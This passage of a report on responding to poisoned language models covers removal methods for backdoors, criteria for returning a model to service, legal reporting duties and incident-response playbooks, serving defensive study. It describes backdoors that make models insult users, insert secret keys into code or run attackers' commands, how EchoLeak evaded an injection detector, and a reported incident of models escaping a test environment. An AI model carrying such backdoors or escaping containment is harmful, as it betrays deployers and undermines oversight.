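Rollback is the most reliable remedy because the earlier weights never contained the behaviour. It is easiest when the poison is in an adapter. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (November 2026), Fu and Gao poisoned adapters for several open models. They removed the backdoor every time by setting one of the adapter's two matrices to zero, which cancels the adapter's effect and leaves only the clean base model. The organisation then has to train a new adapter, but this took less than nine minutes on 1,000 clean examples for the smallest model they tested, which has half a billion parameters.

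Poison in the pre-training data is much more expensive to undo. If the bad documents are scattered throughout the data, the last clean checkpoint may come from near the start of training, so the developer has to repeat almost all of it. The developer also has to clean the data first, and the screening may miss some of the poison. Even a small amount left behind can matter, because 250 documents were enough to poison a model in the gibberish experiment. A deployer that can't retrain the model will normally have to choose another one.

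Developers should also screen attack data they have captured before training on it. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that retraining on such data can itself poison the model.

### Training the behaviour away

Fine-tuning on good examples may not repair a poisoned model, although it is cheap and keeps the rest of the model. *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic, gave an early warning of this. The researchers deliberately trained backdoors into language models, then applied standard safety training. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which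 made the backdoor harder to find.

Later results are mostly consistent with this. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pre-training survived clean fine-tuning, preference training (which teaches a model to favour better answers) and reinforcement learning. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) found that fine-tuning through a small adapter is especially poor at removing backdoors, which Fu and Gao attribute to the weakness of such small updates. But clean training mostly worked when Souly and colleagues put the clean examples after all the poisoned ones.

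In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared several methods of removing backdoors from two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma and Qwen. They planted six backdoors in each model, which made it insult the user, refuse a request or insert a secret key into code. Before treatment, the backdoors worked about 99% of the time. After fine-tuning on clean examples, they still worked an average of 69% of the time on Gemma and 65% on Qwen, though the treatment nearly removed some backdoors and barely affected others.

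Responders who know the trigger can add it to ordinary prompts and train the model to answer them normally. In the same tests, this cut the success rate of the insult and refusal backdoors to 1% or less, but the code backdoors still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The training prompts were general instructions, which may be why the repair did not carry over to programming. Responders should therefore include the tasks where the backdoor does harm in both the training examples and the tests afterwards.

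### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to leave a model as if it had never trained on certain examples. Retraining without them does this exactly but takes far more computation, so most research looks for ways to approximate the result by adjusting the existing weights. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) tested such approximations on image classifiers and language models. None of them reliably removed the effects of the poison, even when allowed a lot of computation. This is discouraging because the tests used a known set of poisoned examples, and responders seldom have a complete list.

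*DUP* (2025) combines detection and repair. A detector flags examples with unusual activations, and the method then fine-tunes the model through an adapter to unlearn them. The model can't unlearn examples that the detector misses. Fu and Gao cite earlier studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning brought back behaviour that a model had supposedly unlearned.

### Editing the weights

Weight editing has advanced the most in 2026. Many of the new methods assume that a backdoor shifts a model's activations in a particular direction. Researchers estimate this direction, for instance by comparing activations with and without the trigger, and write it as a vector u of length one. They then replace a weight matrix W with W − u(uᵀW). This removes the part of the matrix's output that points along u, so the matrix can no longer shift activations in that direction.

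Kim and colleagues used a version of this method that needs the trigger but no clean copy of the model. It reduced the average success rate to 1.7% on Gemma and 5% on Qwen, and removed the code backdoors completely. The edit can also damage safety training, because the backdoor's direction overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one Gemma test, removing the backdoor without protecting those directions increased harmful answers by 14 percentage points. Protecting four of them cut the increase to 6 points.

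Other methods need less information about the attack. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) compares an adapted model with a trusted base model and doesn't need the trigger. It relies on the finding that five backdoored adapters shifted the model's refusal directions much more than a clean one did. For models that handle both images and text, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports near-zero attack success after a single edit based on a small set of clean examples.

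Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, studied the hardest case, in which responders have neither the trigger nor a clean model. They first looked for where the backdoor was stored in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model built from a stack of similar blocks. The backdoor still worked when they undid the changes poisoning had made to one type of layer in up to 11 consecutive blocks, and even when they shuffled those changes between blocks. This suggests that the model held many redundant copies of the backdoor, which would explain why removing one part seldom helps.

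The method in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors* makes several copies of the suspect model and plants a different known backdoor in each. The parts that change in the same way in every copy are probably the ones that link triggers to behaviour. The method resets those parts, then fine-tunes the model to restore its fluency, which takes only about 200 clean examples according to the project's website. But when Kim and colleagues tested the method, the attacks still worked 38% of the time on Gemma and 28% on Qwen.

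In November 2026, Antipov reported on this method and two newer ones in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*. One isolates a backdoor in a separate part of the model during training, so the developer can switch that part off before release. In most tests, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%. It does not help with a model someone else has already trained. The other method, also from Li and Kim, removes suspicious directions from an adapter. It cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to below 10% without retraining, and the model kept most of the skills gained from the adapter.

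In a harder test of this adapter method, Fu and Gao cleaned a poisoned adapter on their smallest model, and the attack success rate fell to zero. They then fine-tuned the cleaned model on five poisoned examples. After one pass through the examples, the attack worked 92% or 97% of the time, depending on how they had chosen the directions to remove. The clean base model's rate was still zero after training on the same five examples. The editing had disabled the backdoor without fully removing it, so the cleaned model relearned it quickly.

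The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because five examples can poison a clean model almost as easily. After a second pass, the backdoor also worked every time in the clean base model. The finding matters most to an organisation that will keep fine-tuning the repaired model on data from the same source, since the backdoor may return very quickly if the attacker's examples are still in that data. An organisation that never trains the model again does not face this risk.

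Fu and Gao's own method resists revival better. With added protection based on a clean adapter, the attack success rate was still zero after one pass, 25% after two passes in their main test (43% in a larger test), and 100% after three. They ran most of these tests on the half-billion-parameter model, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones. The simple form of their edit also failed on one of the seven model configurations tested, lowering attack success only from 17.5% to 16.2%.

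### Filtering outputs

A filter blocks the harmful result without changing the model's weights. For the insurer, it could be a line of ordinary code that stops the system from paying the suspect garage automatically, whatever the model outputs. Responders can add this rule within an hour, and it remains useful while they look for a replacement model.

Filters work best when the harmful action has a form that software can recognise. Fu and Gao used one that analyses the structure of a command before it runs, and it caught the malicious command in all six kinds of disguise they tried. Subtle faults, such as a security hole in otherwise normal code or a slightly generous valuation, are much harder to filter out. A filter may also miss a different action set off by a second trigger. Filtering is a good way to contain a poisoned model for a few days, but it does not justify keeping the model in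 service.

### Returning to service

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking a model's performance, safety and legal compliance before it goes live again. For a suspected poisoning, the team also needs answers about the attack itself. The following conditions are a reasonable minimum:

- **Origin.** The new model's hash matches a version from before the poisoning, or the team has rebuilt the model from data and code that it has checked.
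- **Entry route.** The team has closed the way in, for example by removing a dataset, cancelling a stolen password or fixing the version that a system downloads. If it doesn't know the way in, it has restricted all the plausible ones.
- **The attack.** The known trigger and close variants of it no longer have any effect, in the tasks and settings where the model will work.
- **Ordinary work.** The model still does its job and still refuses harmful requests.
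- **Past harm.** Someone is responsible for finishing the review of old decisions, even if the service restarts first.
- **A way back.** Staff know which signs would make them stop the model again, and they have a replacement ready.

By the same arithmetic as for the random sample of decisions, if the attack fails in all of 300 varied tests, the team can be 95% confident that it works less than about 1% of the time. Getting below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests, all without a successful attack. Even then, the model could still have a different trigger.

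The team should read some of the model's written answers as well as its test scores. Harabor and colleagues found that trying to switch off a backdoor by steering a model's activations can damage its writing in ways that multiple-choice benchmarks miss. The team should also test safety separately, because one fine-tuning method that Kim and colleagues compared almost removed the backdoors from Gemma but increased harmful answers by 20 percentage points.

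A model with repaired weights should meet a higher standard than a clean replacement, since nobody can show that the backdoor is completely gone. The team could fine-tune a spare copy on a few poisoned examples, as Fu and Gao did, and measure how quickly it relearns the attack compared to how quickly a clean model of the same type learns it. If the repaired model learns much faster, some of the backdoor is probably still there. A repaired model may be acceptable for drafting text that a person will read, but it is a poor choice for an agent that can make payments or run commands.

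Even a clean replacement should go into service in stages. *SoK* describes a "bounded deployment", in which a system has limited permissions and connections, a person approves sensitive actions, and operators can quickly restore an earlier version. The insurer could have its new model recommend decisions for two weeks while staff approve every payment, then let it pay small claims by itself. It should keep the suspect checkpoint as evidence in isolated storage, named so that nobody mistakes it for a working model.

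## Who has to be told about a poisoned model?

An organisation that finds a poisoned model often has no clear legal duty to report it. Most breach-notification laws apply when personal data is exposed, and many other incident rules apply only when a service fails or people are harmed. A backdoor that nobody has triggered may have caused none of these. Other users of the same model usually need a warning most, but whether they get one depends largely on contracts and goodwill.

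### Why breach-notification laws fit poorly

Lawmakers wrote breach notification laws with stolen records in mind. In the US, state laws generally apply when someone acquires certain kinds of personal information, such as Social Security numbers or bank login details, without authorisation. Gold points out that an attacker can poison a model without obtaining any such information. The company then has to choose between reporting too much, which can cause alarm and lawsuits, and reporting too little, which can bring penalties if the incident comes out later.

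The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Gold groups the GDPR with the US laws as a poor fit for poisoning, but the word "alteration" means that a breach doesn't have to expose anything. How far the word reaches depends on what the attacker changed:

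- **Real people's records.** If an attacker changes 500 borrowers in a training set from "repaid" to "defaulted", that is plainly an alteration of personal data.
- **Invented records or web pages.** These alter nobody's data. If the developer scraped the poison from a public website, there may not have been a breach of security either.
- **Stored results.** If a poisoned model rescores existing customers and overwrites their correct scores, the definition seems to fit. If it scores a new applicant wrongly, there was no earlier score to alter. The wrong score may still break the GDPR's separate rule on accuracy, but that rule has no reporting deadline.
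- **Weights.** The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because people can sometimes extract the data from it. Changing such a model's weights might therefore alter personal data. This is the weakest of the arguments, since someone would have to show that the change affected information about an identifiable person.

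Even a clear alteration needs no report to the authority if it is unlikely to put people at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring reports only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours, so a company should check whether the change has become law.

### The main reporting rules

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
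| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority, and the people affected if their risk is high | 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
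| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, including 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025, for companies that sign |
| NIS2 (EU) | An incident at an essential or important organisation that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | National incident response team or authority | October 2024, through national laws |
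| DORA (EU) | A major computer-related incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, normally within 24 hours of awareness | Financial supervisor | January 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | Unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury, and certain other incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority able to deal with the danger | January 2026 |
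| RAISE Act (New York) | A safety incident involving a large developer's frontier model | 72 hours | State office within the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| CIRCIA (US) | A serious cyber incident at a covered infrastructure organisation | 72 hours, or 24 after a ransom payment | CISA | Awaiting a final rule |
| Securities rules (US) | A cybersecurity incident that a listed company judges material | 4 business days after that judgement | Public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission | December 2023 |

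NIS2, DORA and the US securities rules fit poisoning best because their definitions of an incident include a loss of integrity. NIS2, for example, covers events that compromise the integrity of stored data, which includes model weights. The rules exclude smaller incidents based on disruption, financial impact or the number of people affected. A dormant backdoor could fall below all of these thresholds, although NIS2 also covers incidents that could cause severe disruption, even if they have not done so.

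The AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks that include model poisoning, but its reporting duty depends on harm. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that this duty, in Article 73, has applied since 2 August 2026. It probably has no practical effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them start later. Those rules were postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by those dates will generally stay exempt unless their design changes significantly.

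California's law covers weight tampering better than data poisoning. An intruder who overwrites a checkpoint has clearly modified the weights without authority. When a developer trains on poisoned web pages, its own authorised training run changes the weights, so the developer could argue that there was no unauthorised modification. In either case, this trigger applies only if someone has died or been hurt.

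The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) could eventually cover a wide range of owners and operators in 16 sectors, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). Mascellino reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

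### When the deadline starts

Confirming a poisoning can take weeks, but several of these deadlines start much earlier. CIRCIA's 72 hours will run from when an organisation reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Under Article 73, a provider has to report as soon as it establishes a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm. Neither rule requires proof that someone acted deliberately. A team that can reproduce the bad behaviour and has traced it to the weights may have to report before it knows whether there was an attacker.

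DORA allows a little more room. If a bank doesn't recognise an incident as major in the first 24 hours, it has four hours to report it once it does. This helps when a poisoning looks like an ordinary fault for the first week, but the bank should record when it learned each fact, since a supervisor may ask why the classification took so long.

Article 73 also prohibits a provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates, overwritten training data and edited logs as examples of such changes. A provider that wants to retrain a poisoned model should therefore notify the authorities before it starts, though the article does not require their permission.

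### A bank with no exposed data

Suppose a bank in Dublin fine-tunes a model to score loan applications. A contractor adds 200 invented applications to the training data, which teach the model to approve anyone introduced by a particular broker. Over two months, the bank lends €20,000 each to 150 people the broker introduced. Nobody has seen customer data without authorization.

The bank probably has nothing to report under the GDPR, because the contractor invented the training records and the model scored new applicants. If the contractor had edited real customers' repayment histories, the bank would have a personal data breach to assess.

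DORA is more likely to apply, and for banks it replaces the reporting duty in NIS2. An incident that affects a critical service is major if it also involves malicious unauthorised access that could lead to data losses, or if it meets two of several other thresholds. Lending is probably a critical service. One threshold is costs and losses above €100,000, which the bank would pass if six of the 150 borrowers repaid nothing. Another is harm to the integrity of critical data, and the bad training records and loan decisions could well count as that. The bank should therefore prepare to notify its supervisor, the Central Bank of Ireland.

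The AI Act would add little in this case, even after December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, and the bank would be the provider because it built the system for its own use. But Article 73 requires firms with equivalent reporting duties under other laws to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and the European Commission treats DORA as equivalent. Approving a dishonest broker's clients is fraud rather than discrimination, so the bank would have little to report under Article 73.

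The result changes if the contractor teaches the model to reject people from certain neighbourhoods. The European Commission gives a nearly identical example of a reportable infringement, provided the effect is large in scale. The bank would then have up to 15 days to report, again to its financial supervisor, which acts as the market surveillance authority for banks.

If the bank belonged to a US-listed group, the parent company would also have to decide whether the incident was material to investors. Loans worth €3 million would rarely be material to a large bank on size alone, but damage to its reputation could be.

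### A provider with an altered checkpoint

Now suppose an intruder with a stolen password replaces the checkpoint on a provider's download page. After nine days and 40,000 downloads, a user notices that the file's hash doesn't match the published one. The new weights contain a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command, but nobody has reported any harm.

California's 15-day reporting duty doesn't apply to this tampering, because no one has died or been injured. The GDPR doesn't apply unless the intruder also reached personal data, and NIS2 applies only if the provider belongs to a sector it covers, such as cloud computing. A publicly listed provider would have to consider a securities filing.

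The EU's rules for general-purpose models are the most likely to require a report. The AI Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it requires providers of such models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), part of a voluntary code that sets out one way to comply, has a separate five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which should cover a swapped checkpoint. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the code must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

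The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI told the office about an incident in July in which its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The case for having to report a dormant backdoor is weaker because it has not yet damaged anything.

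A provider of a smaller model might not have to report the swap to any regulator, even with 40,000 copies of the backdoor in circulation. If the backdoor later leaks personal data from a hospital, the hospital has 72 hours to report its own breach and may not know the provider was involved.

### What contracts should require

Contracts can fill some of these gaps. Gold warns that agreements written for conventional breaches may not cover a supplier whose compromised model causes harm in its customers' systems, and recommends terms on model integrity and cooperation. The Coalition for Secure AI likewise wants organisations to set disclosure deadlines for supply-chain compromises in advance. For poisoning, a deployer would want at least these terms:

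| Term | Why the deployer needs it |
|---|---|
| Notice within 24 hours of a well-founded suspicion | Its own legal deadlines can be that short, and proof may take weeks |
| A version number and hash for every release, with no silent updates | It can work out which version made which decisions |
| Storage of old versions and logs for an agreed period | Without them, nobody can reconstruct the incident |
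| Tests of the deployer's own cases on old and new versions | It can't run a controlled comparison without the weights |
| The names of base models and outside data suppliers | It can tell when another company's warning affects it |
| Access for an independent investigator | The provider has an interest in finding nothing wrong |
| A rule on who pays for investigation and review | Re-examining old decisions may cost more than replacing the model |

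Contracts should require providers to give notice when they suspect poisoning, because a clause that refers to a "confirmed compromise" might never take effect. Providers will resist a very low threshold, since every strange output could then lead to a warning. A reasonable middle ground is to require notice once the provider can reproduce the suspicious behaviour or finds an unauthorised change to a file.

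EU law already requires some of this for financial firms. DORA requires their contracts to oblige technology suppliers to help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. For critical functions, the contract must also include rights of access, inspection and audit. A small company with a standard chatbot subscription has no such leverage. It can compare providers' published terms and keep a second model ready, but it is unlikely to negotiate access to the weights for an investigator.

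Someone who downloads a free model, like the insurer in the earlier example, usually has no supplier to turn to, and the licence probably disclaims liability.

### Who can investigate a closed model?

A deployer that uses a model only through a provider's service can document the bad behaviour but can't find its cause. Usually only the provider can do that, so its customers have to trust its account. An independent specialist could examine the model on the provider's premises and give the deployer only the conclusions. This would protect the provider's secrets better than handing over files.

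Regulators have stronger powers under the AI Act. Once its high-risk rules apply, market surveillance authorities can demand full access to a system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. They can also get the source code, but only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and have exhausted other methods. The access provisions do not mention weights, which is a problem if the weights were tampered with, although a provider's general duty to cooperate may be enough to get access to them.

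Under the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident has to inform the provider immediately, which the European Commission interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. The deployer therefore has a reason to keep its own prompts and outputs, since it may have to write the report without help.

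### Warning everyone downstream

A provider that runs the model itself can switch every customer to a clean version at once. It still has to tell them about the poisoning, because otherwise they won't know that past decisions they made using the poisoned model need checking. The notice should give the affected versions and dates so that each customer can search its own records.

Files that people have already downloaded are much harder to deal with. The provider can email registered users and ask the hosting site to message accounts that fetched the file, but these messages won't reach people who downloaded it anonymously or copied it from somewhere else. The provider should also contact the publishers of models derived from the checkpoint, whose users may never have heard of the original.

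The provider should withdraw the file and leave a prominent notice on the page with the hashes of the bad and good versions, so that anyone can check a copy in minutes. Deleting the file without a notice is a mistake, because it stops new downloads but leaves existing users unaware of the problem, and they may assume the page has moved. If the provider has found the trigger, it has to be more careful, because publishing the trigger would let users test derived models but would also let anyone attack copies still in use. The provider could publish the hashes immediately, give the trigger privately to the main deployers and security companies, and release it more widely once they have had time to act.

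How soon to warn people depends on the evidence. A mismatched hash is enough for a public notice the same day. If the only sign is a pattern in the outputs, the provider might first ask a few large deployers to check for it, since a false alarm could lead thousands of companies to switch off a working model.

### Sharing reports voluntarily

Other organisations can learn from a poisoning even if they don't use the affected model. Alongside ATLAS, MITRE runs a scheme for companies to share AI incidents with the names removed. Sector groups, such as the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center for banks, serve a similar purpose for their members. The AI Incident Database is open to everyone and works best for incidents that are already public.

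In the US, companies can also report to CISA, which released a more detailed form in November 2026. Mascellino writes that the reported information can qualify for protection from disclosure. Companies use the form to report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. An incident caused by poisoned web data may involve none of these, so a company reporting one should also name the matching technique in ATLAS.

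Fear of legal trouble still discourages companies from sharing information about threats. A 2015 US law protects them from some lawsuits when they do share it. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reports that infrastructure associations asked Congress in November to renew the law for another ten years. The European Commission has said that a provider doesn't admit wrongdoing by reporting a serious incident, as act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

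### What a useful report contains

A report that says only "our model was poisoned" helps nobody. Another organisation should be able to use it to check whether it has the same problem. The following details matter most:

- **The model.** Its name, version and base model, and the hashes of the affected file and the last known-good one.
- **The behaviour.** What the model did, how often, and how often a clean version did the same under the same conditions.
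- **The route.** The dataset, account, supplier or stored file through which the change arrived, or a plain statement that this is unknown.
- **The evidence.** How sure the team is, from suspected to confirmed poisoning, and why.
- **The response.** Which tests found the problem, which missed it, and which repairs failed.

The European Commission's draft form for Article 73, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for when the incident happened, when someone detected it, and when the company realised it had to report it. A report of poisoning should also say when the bad data or file first arrived, which may be months earlier.

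Regulators will probably also want to know what the company changed afterwards. When the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026, it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessments, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, so a company can add these answers as its investigation progresses.

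## How should a response plan cover poisoning and prompt injection?

An organisation can cover poisoning and prompt injection by extending its existing incident response plan. The organisation needs a list of its models, clear incident categories, a severity scale that takes bad decisions into account, someone with authority to switch a model off, a tested fallback and a playbook for each attack. Published guidance supplies many of these parts but is more complete for prompt injection than for poisoning.

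### What the published guidance offers

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff who may know little about AI. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework, approved three months later, includes six sample playbooks. In-Q-Tel's guidebook dates from 2024, and Brennen presented its main recommendations again in 2026. CISA's January 2025 playbook covers how companies and government can share information on AI security incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined incident and decide what they would do. CISA intended to use the lessons from these exercises in its playbook.

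| Guidance | On poisoning | On prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | A playbook for finding poisoned training data, and general advice to roll back or retrain | A playbook that continues to containment, and three more for memory and knowledge bases |
| OWASP | Steps for an organisation's own models, its supply chain and models it buys access to | Logging, alert rules and containment measures |
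| Brennen | General policy topics and a containment plan for every AI system | The same |
| CISA | Information sharing between companies and government | The same |

OWASP has the most practical advice on handling a suspect model, because the steps depend on who runs it. If the organisation runs the model itself, staff shut down the software that serves it and disconnect the server. If a supplier runs it, staff cut the connection to the supplier and change the access keys. OWASP then gives five options for recovery: retire the model, roll it back, retrain it on verified data, confine it to limited uses, or temporarily filter its outputs.

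The guide is harder to use under pressure because most of it is long lists with few decision points. One containment list covers both injection and poisoning, but most of its items suit injection or model theft. A team that followed it might limit the number of queries to a poisoned model, which would at best slow the damage. OWASP also treats "AI model poisoning" as another name for data poisoning, so a reader who suspects weight tampering has to look in the supply chain chapter.

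Some of the advice on injection has a similar weakness. One of OWASP's example rules suspends an access key after more than 50 failed content checks from one internet address within ten minutes. That could stop someone who keeps trying direct injections, but EchoLeak needed only one email.

In-Q-Tel's guidebook is less specific about attacks but more useful on policy. Brennen lists nine topics for a response policy to address, including how to reproduce an incident, how to keep a reliable record of who handled the evidence, and when to watch an attacker instead of stepping in. With a poisoned model, the team can compromise between watching and stepping in by giving the suspect model copies of real inputs without letting anything act on its answers. Staff can then see who sends inputs that set off the backdoor, while another model or a person does the real work.

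Later US guidance does not add a playbook for poisoning or prompt injection. In May, CISA (2026) and agencies from four other countries released advice on adopting AI agents carefully. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover agents that misbehave without an adversary directing them. In its AI Action Plan, the US government asks NIST to include AI in response standards and in the portable kits that response teams carry, but in May Raunak and Cihon (2026) of NIST were still presenting proposed definitions of an AI incident.

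### Where the sample playbooks stop

The Coalition for Secure AI writes its playbooks in CACAO, a format that lets software carry out some steps and people do the rest. The playbook for poisoned training data has only two steps. First, a program scans the dataset for odd labels and for shifts in the overall pattern of the data. Then a person reviews the scores and judges how likely poisoning is, but the playbook gives no further steps even if poisoning seems likely.

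The Coalition for Secure AI labels this a detection playbook, so it was never meant to cover the whole response. But the collection has no other playbook for what to do after someone finds poisoning. Under the coalition's own template, every playbook should also cover severity, containment, recovery and communication.

Many of the organisations that might need the playbook also can't use it. By default, the program looks for one table of training data, and checking labels suits a classifier better than a model that learns from free text. The insurer from the earlier example could not begin, because it downloaded a finished checkpoint and has no dataset to scan. If an intruder had altered a checkpoint after training, the dataset would pass the scan and the reviewer would have no reason to look further.

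The prompt injection playbook goes much further. Software scans users' messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack wording. If it finds some, the next step depends on the source:

- For a user's message, the team suspends the session and a person reviews its history.
- For a retrieved document, the system applies stricter checks, ranks the document lower or removes the content.
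- For an agent's configuration, the team takes the agent offline.

In each case the security team then gets an alert, and someone records the incident. Under the memory playbook, staff also isolate the suspect session, compare the new memories with earlier harmless ones, and delete or relabel the bad entries. The two playbooks for attacks on knowledge bases call for removing suspect items from use while people review them, then cleaning or rebuilding the search index.

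Even these playbooks leave gaps. Checking for known wording is a weak test, since the EchoLeak researchers got past Microsoft's detector by wording their instructions as if for a human reader. The injection playbook has no step for checking whether the assistant saved the instruction or sent information out. None of the six playbooks ends with repeating the attack to test the repair, although the Coalition for Secure AI recommends this elsewhere in the framework. Only the playbook for stolen cloud credentials includes a step for telling regulators and customers.

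An organisation can fix the poisoning playbook without much work, because CACAO has steps that branch and steps that start another playbook. The playbook currently ends after the review, but it could branch three ways there. If the reviewer thinks poisoning is likely, the team starts the response. If the reviewer can't tell, the team pauses training on that dataset and asks for a second opinion. If the data looks clean, the reviewer records which checks were run and on which version of the data, so that a later team knows what the result covers.

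### The inventory

A response team can't act on a warning about a checkpoint if nobody knows whether the organisation uses it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a complete list of the models in use, with each one's owner, data, risks and importance. For poisoning, each entry should also record:

- the model's version, file hash and base model, and any adapter or chat template
- the datasets that the organisation used to train or fine-tune it
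- every place where it runs, including trials and compressed copies
- the decisions it makes and the tools it can use
- the known-good version, and the reason for trusting it
- the fallback, and the date when someone last tried it

Writing down the reason for trusting a version can expose a problem before an attack does. The insurer would have to write in its entry that its only version came from a stranger and that nobody had checked it. A manager who read that might have chosen another model, or at least kept this one away from payments.

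An organisation that buys access to a hosted model can record the provider's version name instead of a hash. It should also note whether the provider can change the model without changing the name, since in that case the recorded name is of little use.

### Categories and when to use them

Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected* describes how Google separates cybersecurity incidents, which concern a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic. A poisoned model fits both descriptions, so a company with separate teams for the two needs to agree in advance which team leads. OWASP's lists of signs for telling the two apart also overlap, because a mismatched model hash appears on both.

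A plan can avoid much of this argument by giving each category a low and practical entry test:

- Suspected model poisoning: a credible source warns about a model or dataset in the inventory, a model file changes without an approved update, or the same input repeatedly causes harmful behaviour in a clean session.
- Prompt injection: text from an attacker makes a system use a tool, reveal information or save a memory.
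- Poisoned memory or knowledge base: the attacker's text is still in a store after the session has ended.
- Malware in a model package: loading or setting up the model runs unexpected code.
- Unexplained model failure: the model does harm, and none of the other tests fits yet.

The last category lets staff classify a case on the first morning without guessing. The team should save the same evidence as for poisoning and review the case's category within a day. A case can belong to several categories at once.

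The test for injection deliberately excludes successful injections that do no harm. OWASP suggests teaching employees that not every successful injection needs to be reported. If a visitor gets a shop's chatbot to write a rude poem, a log entry is enough. If the same chatbot can issue refunds, the team should find out whether the visitor could have obtained a refund.

### A severity scale that counts decisions

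Many organisations grade a breach by the number of exposed records, which would give a poisoned model the lowest grade if no data leaked. OWASP recommends counting the users, customers and important decisions that a compromised model influenced. It scores each type of impact from 1 to 4 and uses the highest score for the whole incident. An insurer could apply that idea with a scale like this one, whose thresholds are only examples:

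| Score | Exposed records | Affected decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None, or only drafts that a person checked |
| 2 | Fewer than 500 | Up to 100 that staff can correct |
| 3 | 500 to 10,000 | 101 to 10,000 that staff can correct |
| 4 | More than 10,000 | More than 10,000, or any that could injure someone or that nobody can correct |

The insurer's model handled 36,000 claims in four months and approved about 21,600 of them without human review. If the team counts every decision the backdoor could have changed, the incident scores 1 for records and 4 for decisions, so its overall score is 4. An average would have been 2.5, which might have been too low to page anyone overnight. If the team later finds that the backdoor affected only 40 claims from one garage, the overall score drops to 2.

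The drawback is that almost any suspicion about a heavily used model starts with the highest score. The team should therefore treat the first score as provisional and rescore after a day. Otherwise, staff may learn to ignore the highest score.

OWASP also gives sample deadlines of 15 minutes to start containing a critical incident, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore service. The 15-minute deadline is realistic if the person on call can cut the model's permissions, but the four-hour one is realistic only if a known-good version is ready to load. If the plan relies on retraining to remove a backdoor within four hours, staff will probably miss the deadline or be tempted to skip the tests.

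### Who can switch the model off

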